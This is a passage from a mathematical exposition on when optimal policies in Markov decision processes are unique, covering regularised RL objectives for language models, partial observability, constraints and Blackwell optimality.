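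L can lie inside one of the hyperplanes even though the optimal policy is unique for almost every reward function in L. Suppose an agent in a single state has four actions with rewards 0, 0, x and −x. The first two actions are equally good for every x, but whenever x is nonzero, one of the other two is better than the rest and the optimal policy is unique. Uniqueness fails on a set of positive volume in L exactly when some policy is optimal on such a set and L lies inside one of that policy's own hyperplanes.

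### Rewards with finitely many levels

Computers store rewards to finite precision, and people often score outcomes on a scale with only a few levels. If each reward can take only k values, there are finitely many reward functions. They form a null set, so the theorem about almost every reward does not apply to them, but we can use a counting argument instead.

Draw each r(s, a) independently and uniformly from k levels. Take one state–action pair (s, a) and hold all other rewards fixed. Let B be the highest value from s among policies that never take a there, and let C be the highest value among policies that always do. B does not depend on r(s, a). C strictly increases with r(s, a), because the agent collects that reward on its first step. If a ties with another action for best in s, then B = C, which can be true for at most one level of r(s, a). The probability that a is part of a tie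 is therefore at most 1/k, and adding up over all pairs gives

probability of any tie ≤ |S||A|/k,

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions in each. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 65,536 levels (the number of values that 16 bits can represent), the bound is about 6%. With 100 levels it is 40, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

A tie always involves at least two pairs, so the bound can be halved to about 3%, but it can't be improved much further. Suppose that in each state all four actions have the same transition probabilities, so that only the immediate reward matters. The highest of the four rewards is then unique with probability (1 − 1/k)², and the chance of no tie in any of the 1,000 states is (1 − 1/k)²⁰⁰⁰. With k = 65,536 levels, the chance of a tie is 3.0%. With 100 levels, the chance of avoiding one is about two in a billion.

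The argument closely resembles the isolation lemma from *Matching is as easy as matrix inversion* (Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani, 1987). For any family of subsets of n elements, if each element gets a random whole-number weight from 1 to N, then exactly one subset in the family has the lowest total weight with probability at least 1 − n/N. The proof also fixes all weights but one, and the remaining weight can then cause a tie at only one value. In the original application, the elements are the edges of a graph and the subsets are its perfect matchings, which pair up all the vertices.

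The number of subsets does not appear in the lemma, just as the number of policies does not appear in the bound on ties. Counting hyperplanes would give a much weaker bound, because each one contains up to a fraction 1/k of the possible reward functions. An MDP with ten states and four actions per state has up to 15.7 million hyperplanes, so with k = 65,536 levels the bound would be 240. The bound |S||A|/k is 0.0006 for the same MDP.

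This bound depends on independence, which real scoring rules often violate. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers, every correct response receives 1 and every incorrect one receives 0. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses this set-up. If we treat the prompt as a state and each complete response as an action, all correct responses tie. As Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that always gives the same correct response scores exactly as well as one that spreads its probability over all the correct responses. The optimal policy is therefore not unique whenever there are two or more correct responses.

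### Objectives with a penalty or bonus for randomness

Many training methods add a second term to the reward. For language models, it is usually a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, such as the model before reinforcement learning. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its purpose in training from human feedback is to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. The objective for a single prompt is

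E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The sum runs over the responses y, the expectation is over responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when π and π_ref are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π assigns positive probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref.

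The optimum has an explicit formula,

p(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman gives a short proof. Substituting p into the definition of the divergence and rearranging shows that the objective equals

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest only when π = p, so every reward has a unique optimum. For the zero reward, the optimum is π_ref itself. For any reward, the optimum gives positive probability to every response that π_ref allows, so it is deterministic only if π_ref allows just one response.

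Dymetman uses an example with five possible responses, of which the first three are correct. The reference probabilities and the limit as β goes to 0 come from that example, and the formula gives the values in the columns between them.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.199 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.322 | 0.437 | 0.44 |
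| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.263 | 0.358 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0 |

In the limit, the penalty breaks the tie between correct responses by keeping them in the same proportions as under the reference policy, so the limiting policy still randomises. It would be deterministic if only one response had the highest reward.

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) extend uniqueness to discounted MDPs with many states in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. In each state, they subtract from the expected value a strongly convex function of the action probabilities, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Because the expected value is linear in these probabilities, the result has exactly one maximum. The modified Bellman equation still has exactly one solution, so each state has one optimal value and one best distribution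 over actions. As with the KL penalty, the theorem holds for every reward.

One such function is the negative of the entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so subtracting its negative rewards the agent for randomness. In the stop-or-wait problem with γ = 0.9 and y = 10, waiting is worth 9. If stopping is also worth 9, the entropy-regularised optimal policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. If stopping is worth 8, an entropy bonus of weight 1 makes the agent wait with probability 0.73, and reducing the weight to 0.1 raises this to 0.99995. Geist and colleagues also show that an entropy bonus of weight α reduces the agent's ordinary reward by at most α log|A|/(1 − γ), which is about 1.4 for four actions with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

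*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the entropy-regularised policy from the "Boltzmann-rational" one. Both choose each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its value. The entropy-regularised policy includes future entropy bonuses in these values, whereas the Boltzmann-rational policy uses the ordinary optimal advantages, as if the agent would act optimally after the current step. Each reward gives exactly one policy of each kind, and neither policy is deterministic in a state with more than one action. The distinction matters when an observer tries to infer the reward from the policy.

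Entropy and KL terms give every action positive probability, a property that other penalties lack. Moving probability ε to an unused action can reduce reward in proportion to ε, but it lowers an entropy or KL penalty in proportion to ε log(1/ε), which is larger when ε is small enough. An example of a different penalty in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) has two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8, a uniform reference policy, and a penalty of weight 1/10 that is quadratic in the probabilities. The optimal policy always takes the better action. Differentiating the objective shows that this happens whenever the rewards differ by at least 0.2, so the optimal policy is deterministic on an open set of rewards. With a KL penalty of the same weight, it would take the better action about 95% of the time.

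A policy can give every action positive probability and still be almost deterministic. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the full-support result that a regularised generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". This holds for exact collapse, but if the reference policy makes one correct answer 99 times as likely as another, the optimal policy does too, at every β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target distribution tends to be concentrated when regularisation is weak or when correct answers earn equal rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a language model can give every token (word or part of a word) positive probability while some whole responses remain extremely unlikely.

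The uniqueness proof also requires every distribution to be available, but a neural network can represent only some. The best of these are those with the smallest divergence from p, and there may be more than one. Dymetman argues that a small β then tends to push training towards a few correct responses instead of the spread-out limit in the table. In the five-response example, once β is small enough, a policy that puts 88% of its probability on one correct answer and is right 98% of the time beats a policy that stays close to the ideal proportions but is right only 93% of the time.

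Some recent methods drop the KL penalty, which brings back the original ties. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, say that maximising reward alone "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse", but the objective requires collapse onto a single response only if no other response has an equally high reward. When several responses tie for the highest reward, collapse is one of infinitely many optimal outcomes, and the training process determines which one occurs.

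### States that look alike

In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives an observation that may not identify the state. A memoryless policy chooses an action, or a probability for each action, from the current observation alone. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives an example that, in its smallest version, has two actions and two states that give the same observation. Action 1 is right in state 1, and action 2 is right in state 2. The right action earns +1 and moves the agent to a random state, while the wrong one earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is.

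An agent that always takes action 1 eventually reaches state 2, where it stays and earns −1 at every step. An agent that always takes action 2 likewise ends up in state 1, earning −1 at every step. If the agent takes action 1 with probability p, it spends a fraction 1 − p of its time in state 1 and p in state 2, so its long-run average reward is −(1 − 2p)². The best memoryless policy takes each action with probability 1/2 and earns 0 on average.

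This is not a coincidence of the chosen numbers. For arbitrary rewards r(s, a), the long-run average is

p(1 − p)[r(1,1) + r(2,2)] + (1 − p)² r(1,2) + p² r(2,1).

This quadratic has its highest point strictly between p = 0 and p = 1 exactly when it rises at p = 0 and falls at p = 1, which means that

r(1,1) + r(2,2) > 2r(1,2) and r(1,1) + r(2,2) > 2r(2,1).

Both inequalities are strict, so a small enough change to the rewards preserves them, and they hold on an open set. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the probability that both hold is about 30%. Whenever both hold, randomising is strictly better than either deterministic policy. The optimum is still unique, because a quadratic that curves downwards has only one highest point.

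The conclusion also holds with discounted rewards. From a random starting state, the coin toss has an expected reward of 0 at every step, so its discounted value is 0. At γ = 0.9, both deterministic policies are worth about −8.2. This gap is large enough that small changes to the rewards do not close it.

With full observation, some corner of the occupancy polytope is always optimal, so some deterministic policy is too. Under partial observation, randomisation can help because a memoryless policy has to act the same way in states that look the same, and so cannot reach every occupancy available to an agent that sees the state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that the occupancies it can reach must also satisfy polynomial conditions. These conditions can produce a curved set whose best point does not correspond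 to a deterministic policy.

Montúfar and Rauh (2017) show in *Geometry of Policy Improvement* that if at most k states can produce a given observation, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most k actions after that observation. If an observation identifies the state, the agent therefore never needs to randomise after it. The theorem holds for every reward function under discounting, and also for long-run average reward under a technical condition on the environment.

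The proof starts with any policy and changes its action probabilities at one observation. For each of the k possible states, the expected value of the next action is linear in these probabilities. Any change that lowers none of these k expected values also lowers none of the policy's long-term values. There is always such a change that uses at most k actions. When k = 1, there is only one linear function to maximise, so one action is enough. In some cases the bound is the best possible. In one of the paper's examples, there are three actions and two states that look alike, and the optimal policy at γ = 0.6 has to mix two of the actions.

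Under partial observation, an optimal memoryless policy may have to be randomised, but almost every state–action reward, in both senses, still has exactly one optimal occupancy among memoryless policies. The optimal value is still a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so it is convex. It is not differentiable at any reward for which two different occupancies are optimal. Since a convex function on a finite-dimensional space is differentiable outside a set that is both null and meagre, all such rewards lie in that set. The optimal policy may not be unique, because different responses to noisy observations can produce the same behaviour.

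An agent with memory may not need to randomise. In the two-state example, an agent that alternates between the two actions is right two-thirds of the time and earns an average of 1/3, which beats the coin toss. After a wrong action it is still in the same state, so its next action is certain to be right. With unlimited memory, an agent can track the probability of each state given everything it has seen, and these probabilities become the states of a new, fully observed MDP. The new MDP generally has infinitely many states, so the hyperplane argument for finite MDPs does not carry over directly. Müller and Montúfar cite results showing that finding an optimal policy with unlimited memory is undecidable over an infinite horizon, while finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

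### Limits on a second quantity

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on the expected total of some other quantity, such as fuel or risk. Suppose that in the stop-or-wait problem each visit to Later uses one unit of fuel, and that the expected use from Start may be at most one half. With γ = 0.9, x = 8 and y = 10, waiting is worth 9 and stopping is worth 8, but always waiting uses too much fuel. Stopping is the only deterministic policy within the limit, but the best policy within it is to wait with probability one half, which is worth 8.5.

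The same randomised policy is the only optimum whenever x < 0.9y. These rewards fill half of the plane of pairs (x, y), so there is a large open set of rewards for which no deterministic policy is optimal. The optimum is unique except on the line x = 0.9y, where every policy within the limit is optimal.

The constraint cuts the occupancy polytope and creates new corners where the cut crosses its edges. Each new corner lies on an edge between two deterministic policies and corresponds to a policy that randomises in one state. The cut polytope still has finitely many corners, so almost every state–action reward has exactly one optimal occupancy, though the policy can vary in states that the agent never reaches.

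The number of constraints limits how much randomisation is necessary. The occupancy of an MDP with n states satisfies n balance equations, and one constraint adds at most one more. At a corner, the number of state–action pairs with positive occupancy is at most the number of equations, so it is at most n + 1. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one pair, which leaves at most one extra. The agent therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions. In general, some optimal policy has no more randomised actions than there are constraints, a rule that *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives from Altman's 1999 work.

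Randomisation can also be necessary without an explicit constraint, if the objective is not an expected total. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers an agent that maximises the average of its worst outcomes. The same kind of count shows that the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, but a deterministic policy may not be enough.

Whether an optimal policy must randomise also depends on when the limit has to hold. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires it to hold after every history the policy can produce, not just on average from the start. A randomised choice then cannot offset an outcome that breaks the limit with one that stays well within it. Each action the agent might pick has to be acceptable by itself, so the agent can always take the best one, and a deterministic optimal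 policy exists again. In the fuel example, an agent that has reached Later is certain to use a full unit, which is over the limit, so under this rule it can never wait.

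## Discount factors close to 1 and Blackwell optimality

The uniqueness theorem requires a fixed discount factor γ, but many problems do not specify one. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that in some applications people introduce γ only to make an algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. One way to avoid choosing γ is to look for a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the stop-or-wait problem with x = 8, y = 10 and all other rewards zero, stopping is better below γ = 0.8 and waiting is better above it, so waiting is the Blackwell-optimal policy.

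### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists

**Theorem (David Blackwell, 1962).** For every reward function on a finite MDP, some deterministic policy is optimal at all discount factors close enough to 1.

*Proof in outline.* By Cramer's rule, each entry of V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r^π is a polynomial in γ divided by det(I − γP^π), which is another polynomial and has no zeros between 0 and 1. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is therefore also a ratio of polynomials. Since a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, the two policies have equal values either at every γ or at only finitely many. There are finitely many states and pairs of deterministic policies, so beyond some discount factor below 1 no two policies change places. A policy that is optimal at any point beyond it stays optimal all the way to 1. ∎

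The proof assumes nothing about the reward, so a Blackwell optimal policy exists for every reward function. Turner and colleagues use the same fact to define the set of optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of the sets of optimal policies when γ rises to 1.

Counting polynomial degrees bounds the number of changes. With n states, the numerator of the difference between two policies' values from a state has degree at most 2n − 1, and γ = 1 is always a root. If the two values are not equal at every discount factor, they are therefore equal at no more than 2n − 2 discount factors below 1. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) describes how the whole interval splits into finitely many pieces on which the set of optimal policies is constant, separated by "irregular" discount factors at which the set changes.

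The same pair of policies can swap more than once. Suppose an agent can accept or decline an offer that pays 4 now, costs 13 one step later and pays 10 the step after that. Accepting is worth

4 − 13γ + 10γ² = 10(γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8),

so the agent should accept if γ is below 0.5, decline if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and accept again if it is above 0.8. Agreement between a short-sighted agent and a very patient one does not settle what happens in between.

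The Blackwell threshold, the smallest discount factor above which the Blackwell-optimal policies stay optimal, is 0.8 in this example. Grand-Clément and Petrik stress that other policies may also be optimal above such a threshold. Suppose the offer instead gives successive rewards of −0.64, 1.6 and −1, so that accepting has value −(γ − 0.8)². Declining is then optimal at every γ, so the threshold is 0, but accepting is also optimal at γ = 0.8. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the "Blackwell discount factor" as a point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is 0.8 in the modified example.

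The two numbers differ only for a null set of state–action rewards. For them to differ, the advantage of some unused action must reach zero and then become negative again as γ varies. This advantage equals r(s, a) + f(γ), where f is a ratio of polynomials that does not involve r(s, a). Unless f is constant, it has finitely many turning points, so if the other rewards are fixed, this can happen for only finitely many values of r(s, a).

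When all rewards and transition probabilities are rational, Grand-Clément and Petrik bound the Blackwell discount factor away from 1. Their argument is that this discount factor is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and any two distinct roots of a polynomial are separated by at least a distance that depends on its degree and coefficients. The stop-or-wait problem gives a simple case. If x < y are positive integers no larger than M, then the Blackwell discount factor x/y is at most 1 − 1/M. The general bound holds whatever the MDP's structure, so solving one discounted problem with γ above it always yields a Blackwell-optimal policy. There is no such bound for real-valued rewards, because x/y can be arbitrarily close to 1.

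### Uniqueness for almost every reward

**Theorem.** For fixed states, actions and transition probabilities, the state–action reward functions with more than one Blackwell-optimal policy lie in a finite union of proper linear subspaces.

*Proof.* Suppose π and π′ are deterministic Blackwell-optimal policies that take different actions in state s, and let a = π′(s). Both are optimal for all γ close to 1, so the advantage A^π(s, a) is zero for all such γ. As a function of γ it is a ratio of polynomials, so it must be zero for every γ. For given π, s and a, each γ contributes one linear equation in the reward, with no constant term, and the rewards that satisfy all these equations form a linear subspace. The subspace is not the whole space, because r(s, a) has coefficient 1 in every equation. There are finitely many choices of π, s and a. ∎

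Every proper subspace lies inside a hyperplane, so the hyperplane lemma applies. Every state–action reward outside a closed, nowhere dense null set has exactly one Blackwell-optimal policy. Averaging over next states extends the result to transition rewards. For state rewards, the policy is unique up to swapping actions with the same transition probabilities, as it is for a fixed γ.

These subspaces can be much smaller than the hyperplanes of ties at a single γ. If all four rewards in the stop-or-wait problem can vary, a tie at a given γ requires x − w = γ(y − z), which defines a three-dimensional set, while a tie at every γ requires both x = w and y = z, which defines a two-dimensional one. But if two actions in a state have identical transition probabilities, a tie at one γ implies a tie at every γ, so the subspace is the same as the hyperplane.

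A policy can be the unique optimum at a given γ without being Blackwell-optimal. For example, at x = 8, y = 10 and γ = 0.7, stopping is the only optimal policy, but waiting is better whenever γ is above 0.8.

*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) proves a probability-one version by a different method. In these games, two players with opposite aims move a token along the edges of a finite graph, and each edge carries a reward. With only one player, the game is an MDP with deterministic transitions. Each reward is a number between −1 and 1 chosen by an adversary, plus independent random noise with density at most φ. With probability 1, exactly one pair of strategies is Blackwell optimal.

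Their proof varies one reward at a time. Suppose that two edges out of the same vertex are both optimal for γ near 1. Some Blackwell-optimal strategy then avoids the first edge, so deleting it would not change the optimal values near γ = 1, and these values do not depend on its reward, u. As γ tends to 1, the value of taking the first edge once and then playing optimally, minus the optimal value, tends to u + C, where C depends only on the other rewards. The edges can therefore tie only if u = −C. When the other rewards are fixed, this has probability zero, and averaging over those rewards leaves the probability at zero.

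Every line parallel to the u-axis meets the set of such ties in at most one point. This makes the set null but not necessarily nowhere dense, since a countable dense set of points in the plane can also meet every vertical line at most once. The subspace proof shows that the set is nowhere dense. It also works for the games, because under a fixed pair of strategies the values are still linear in the rewards, and the reward of an unused edge still appears in its own advantage with coefficient 1.

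### The order of the quantifiers

Swapping the order of "for almost every reward" and "for every discount factor" can change whether a claim is true. The stop-or-wait problem with positive x and y, and all other rewards zero, distinguishes five claims.

| Claim | In measure | In category | Rewards with the tie or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one given γ, almost no reward has a tie | true | true | the line x = γy |
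| Almost no reward has ties at infinitely many γ | true | true | none |
| Almost no reward has a tie at any rational γ | true | true | countably many lines |
| Almost no reward has a tie at any Liouville γ | true | false | uncountably many lines |
| Almost no reward has a tie at any γ | false | false | every reward with x < y |

The claim about infinitely many γ holds in every finite MDP with state–action rewards. Take a reward for which no advantage A^π(s, a) of an unused action is zero at every γ. The rewards this excludes lie in finitely many proper subspaces. The numerator of each advantage is then a nonzero polynomial in γ of degree at most n, so it has at most n zeros. Let N be the number of deterministic policies and m the number of state–action pairs. There are N(m − n) such advantages, so ties occur at no more than nN(m − n) discount factors. If γ has a probability density and is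 independent of the reward, a tie occurs with probability zero.

Ruling out ties at every γ simultaneously differs from ruling them out at a fixed γ because γ becomes another free variable. A tie imposes one equation, which removes a dimension, but varying γ can restore that dimension. In the open region 0 < x < y, a small change to the reward only moves the tie at γ = x/y to a nearby discount factor.

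Rational discount factors are an intermediate case. Each one gives finitely many hyperplanes of ties, so together they give countably many. Each hyperplane is null and nowhere dense, so their union is null and meagre. But in the region 0 < x < y these lines are dense, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any x/y. Almost every reward in the region, in both measure and category, avoids all the lines, but none has a margin around it that is free of ties. With a finite list of discount factors, such as the settings an engineer tries in an experiment, every tie-free reward has such a margin.

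Measure and category always agree in this way for countably many discount factors, but they can disagree for uncountably many. The Liouville numbers, which are both null and residual, give a simple but artificial example.

Consider the rewards with 0 < x < y for which x/y is a Liouville number. For each fixed y, these values of x have total length zero, so the set has zero area. It is nevertheless residual in the region 0 < x < y. The Liouville numbers are residual, so those between 0 and 1 contain the intersection of countably many open dense sets of numbers. For each of these sets, the rewards with x/y in it form an open subset of the region, which is dense because a slight change in x can bring x/y into the set. Every reward in all of these subsets has a Liouville tie. A generic reward in the region, in the sense of category, therefore has a Liouville tie, even though a reward drawn from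 any distribution with a density has one with probability zero.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Almost every reward has a unique Blackwell-optimal policy, but no single discount factor below 1 yields that policy for almost every reward. Let x and y be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If x is at least y, stopping is optimal at every γ and the threshold is 0. If x is smaller, the threshold is x/y. It exceeds 1 − ε when (x, y) lies between the lines x = (1 − ε)y and x = y, in a triangle of area ε/2. So an agent that optimizes with γ = 0.9 misses the Blackwell-optimal policy for 5% of rewards, and one with γ = 0.99 misses it for 0.5%.

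Longer delays make this worse. If the payment y arrived 100 steps after the choice to wait, the threshold would be the hundredth root of x/y whenever x < y. It would exceed 0.99 with probability (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 32%.

The quantity 1/(1 − threshold) measures how far ahead an agent has to look. In the original problem with one step of delay, it exceeds u with probability 1/(2u) for every u above 1. The integral of 1/(2u) diverges, so the quantity has an infinite mean, although it is finite for each reward function. Asadi and colleagues call it the inverse gap and remark that its expected value "may be exponential" in general. It matters to them because the worst-case bound on the number of rounds of policy iteration, which repeatedly switches to better actions, grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ). They get around the large mean by capping the inverse gap at the number of strategies, since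 policy iteration never needs more rounds than that. In the stop-or-wait example, a cap at C gives a mean of 1 + ½ ln C, which is only about 7.9 when C is a million.

To control the threshold in general, Asadi and colleagues show that near-ties are rare. Take an edge from vertex v to vertex v′, and let Δ be the limit, as γ tends to 1, of the advantage of taking that edge once and then playing optimally. The probability that v and v′ have the same long-run average value and that 0 < |Δ| < δ is at most 2δφ. The proof again fixes all the other rewards. Then Δ equals the edge's reward plus a constant, so the reward must fall in an interval of length 2δ, where its density is at most φ. With a single player, Δ cannot be positive, so the interval has length δ and the bound improves to δφ. In the stop-or-wait problem with uniform x and y, the density is 1, so this bound is δ. The probability that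 stopping is worse than waiting by less than δ is δ − δ²/2, which is close to the bound.

A second estimate covers vertices with different long-run averages. For any two vertices, the probability that their averages differ by a nonzero amount below B is at most 2Bmnφ, where m is now the number of edges and n the number of vertices. Together, the two estimates bound the probability that the threshold exceeds 1 − 1/u. This bound falls like (ln u)/u, which is nearly the right rate, but its constant is very large. If all four rewards in the stop-or-wait problem are uniform between 0 and 1, the bound for u = 1,000,000 is about 0.23, whereas the true probability is about one in six million.

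These estimates cover only deterministic transitions. For policy iteration on MDPs with random transitions, Asadi and colleagues cite a running-time lower bound that grows faster than any polynomial even when noise perturbs the input, so their running-time guarantee does not extend to that case.

### Long-run averages and Bellman optimality

When a problem has no natural discount factor, one could also maximise the gain, which is the long-run average reward per step. Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible gain, but a policy with the highest gain need not be Blackwell optimal. In some MDPs, no reward function makes the gain-optimal policy unique. In the stop-or-wait problem, for example, both policies end up in End and receive z at every step from then on, so both have gain z whatever the values of x, w and y.

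The uniqueness proof fails for the gain because it requires a nonzero coefficient. The coefficient of r(s, a) in the gain is the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent takes a in s, which is zero for any state that the agent eventually leaves for good. Two policies that differ only in such states can have the same gain for every reward function.

The bias of a policy captures what the gain misses. It is the expected total, over all steps, of the reward minus the gain (for policies that cycle, one takes the average of the partial sums). From Start, the bias is x − z for stopping and w + y − 2z for waiting. When γ is close to 1, a policy with the same gain from every state has value

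V^π(s) ≈ g^π/(1 − γ) + b^π(s),

where g^π is the gain, b^π is the bias and the error tends to zero. A patient agent therefore compares gains first and biases second. Even the biases can tie: if x = y = 10 and w = z = 0, both policies have bias 10, but stopping delivers the 10 a step earlier and is better at every γ below 1. Further terms of the expansion settle such cases, and a Blackwell-optimal policy is one that comes out best at every order.

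Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, ask when a learner who starts without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities can be confident of having found such a policy. They assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The answer depends on a condition called Bellman optimality. In a communicating MDP, a policy π is Bellman-optimal if its gain is the same from every state and

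g^π + b^π(s) ≥ r(s, a) + P(· | s, a) · b^π for every state s and action a.

All bias-optimal policies satisfy this condition, and all policies that satisfy it are gain-optimal.

Their opening example fits the two-state problem, where an agent can stay in Left or Right or move between them. Staying in Left pays 2, moving from Left pays 0, moving from Right pays 3, and staying in Right pays 2 + θ, where θ is an unknown number near zero. Settling in Left has gain 2 and settling in Right has gain 2 + θ, so the sign of θ determines which is better. At θ = 0 the gains tie, but the biases differ. Settling in Left has bias 0 from Left and 1 from Right, while settling in Right has bias −2 from Left and 0 from Right. Settling in Left is therefore the only bias-optimal policy and the only Blackwell-optimal one.

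The learner still cannot confirm this, because observed rewards are noisy and no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive θ, for which settling in Right would be correct. The inequality shows the cause, which is that settling in Right is also Bellman-optimal at θ = 0. Moving from Right once would give 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from staying, and staying in Left once would give 2 − 2 = 0, the same as moving.

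The Blackwell threshold is also discontinuous at θ = 0, where it is 0 because settling in Left is optimal at every γ. For a small positive θ, the threshold is 2/(2 + θ), which tends to 1 as θ shrinks. At θ = 0.01, settling in Left is best up to γ = 0.99, staying in the starting state is best from there to about 0.995, and settling in Right is best above that.

Boone and Tuynman prove that this example is typical. They study algorithms that recommend a policy at every step and whose probability of error tends to zero. For a given communicating MDP, such an algorithm can have a rule that stops it after a finite time, with the probability of error below any required limit, if and only if the Bellman-optimal policy is unique. The condition is the same whether the aim is a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy.

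The proof that uniqueness is necessary uses unichain policies, under which the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. A unichain Bellman-optimal policy becomes the only Bellman-optimal one if we slightly lower the reward of every action it doesn't take. It then becomes the only gain-optimal one if we add a small chance of a random jump and adjust the rewards to compensate. If there are two such policies, making these changes for each gives two MDPs that are almost indistinguishable from the original but have no optimal policy in common, so no learner can safely stop. Conversely, a unique Bellman-optimal policy remains optimal throughout a neighbourhood whose size the learner can compute, so the learner can safely stop once all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given its data lie within that neighbourhood.

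Learning is possible in every communicating MDP if no stopping rule is required. After t steps, Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats differences smaller than t^(−1/4) as ties and moves on to the next order of bias. At θ = 0, the probability that it recommends settling in Left tends to 1, but the learner never knows when the recommendation has become reliable.

Two of the paper's lemmas imply that such cases are negligible. If a communicating MDP has several Bellman-optimal policies, then it has several unichain ones. And if the inequality is strict for every action that a unichain policy does not use, that policy is the only Bellman-optimal one. So whenever uniqueness fails, there is a unichain policy π with an unused action a in some state s for which

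r(s, a) = g^π + b^π(s) − P(· | s, a) · b^π.

The right-hand side is a linear function of the rewards that π collects, which do not include r(s, a), so the equation defines a hyperplane. There are finitely many choices of π, s and a, so in a communicating MDP with fixed transition probabilities, almost every state–action reward has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, in both senses. In the two-state problem, uniqueness fails only when at least two of the three possible loops (staying in Left, staying in Right and alternating) tie for the highest average reward.

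So for almost every reward, a learner can certify a Blackwell-optimal policy in finite time, but this can take a long time when the reward is near a hyperplane. With noise of variance 1, as in Boone and Tuynman's example, distinguishing θ = 0.01 from θ = 0 takes on the order of 10,000 observations.

### Problems with no Blackwell-optimal policy

Blackwell's proof compares finitely many policies, each with a value that is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study an agent that maximises (1/λ) ln E[e^(λS)], where S is the discounted total reward and λ sets the attitude to risk. Discounting shrinks later rewards and with them the effect of risk, so the best rule for choosing actions usually changes over time, and the comparison must cover infinitely many time-dependent policies. A weaker result than Blackwell's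 holds when all transition probabilities are positive. For any step t, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted optimum uses at step t maximises the long-run risk-sensitive average when the agent uses it at every step.

In a robust MDP the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the agent maximises its value under the worst case in an uncertainty set. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that a robust MDP may have no Blackwell-optimal policy, even if it is "sa-rectangular", meaning that the worst case is taken separately for each state and action. The worst-case value is a minimum over infinitely many ratios of polynomials, and it can keep oscillating as γ tends to 1.

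For example, suppose there is a single choice between two actions, which lead to three possible states whose future rewards are worth 0, 1 and γ. An action's worst case is determined by the smallest value of p₂ + γp₃ over its own set of allowed probabilities, where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the states worth 1 and γ. Let one set be a disc and the other the same disc with a slight ripple in its boundary, so that it stays convex but its minimum rises above and falls below that of the disc infinitely often as γ approaches 1. Neither action is then optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The failure is fragile in this example, because the two worst cases converge and any fixed bonus for one action makes it the better choice from some γ onwards. For given values of the other rewards, the optimal action can keep switching for at most one value of the bonus.

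For sa-rectangular models, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that there is a policy that, for every ε > 0, is within ε of optimal for all γ close enough to 1. They also prove that an exactly Blackwell optimal policy exists when the uncertainty sets are "definable", meaning roughly that simple enough functions describe them. Definable sets include those usually built from standard distances between probability distributions.

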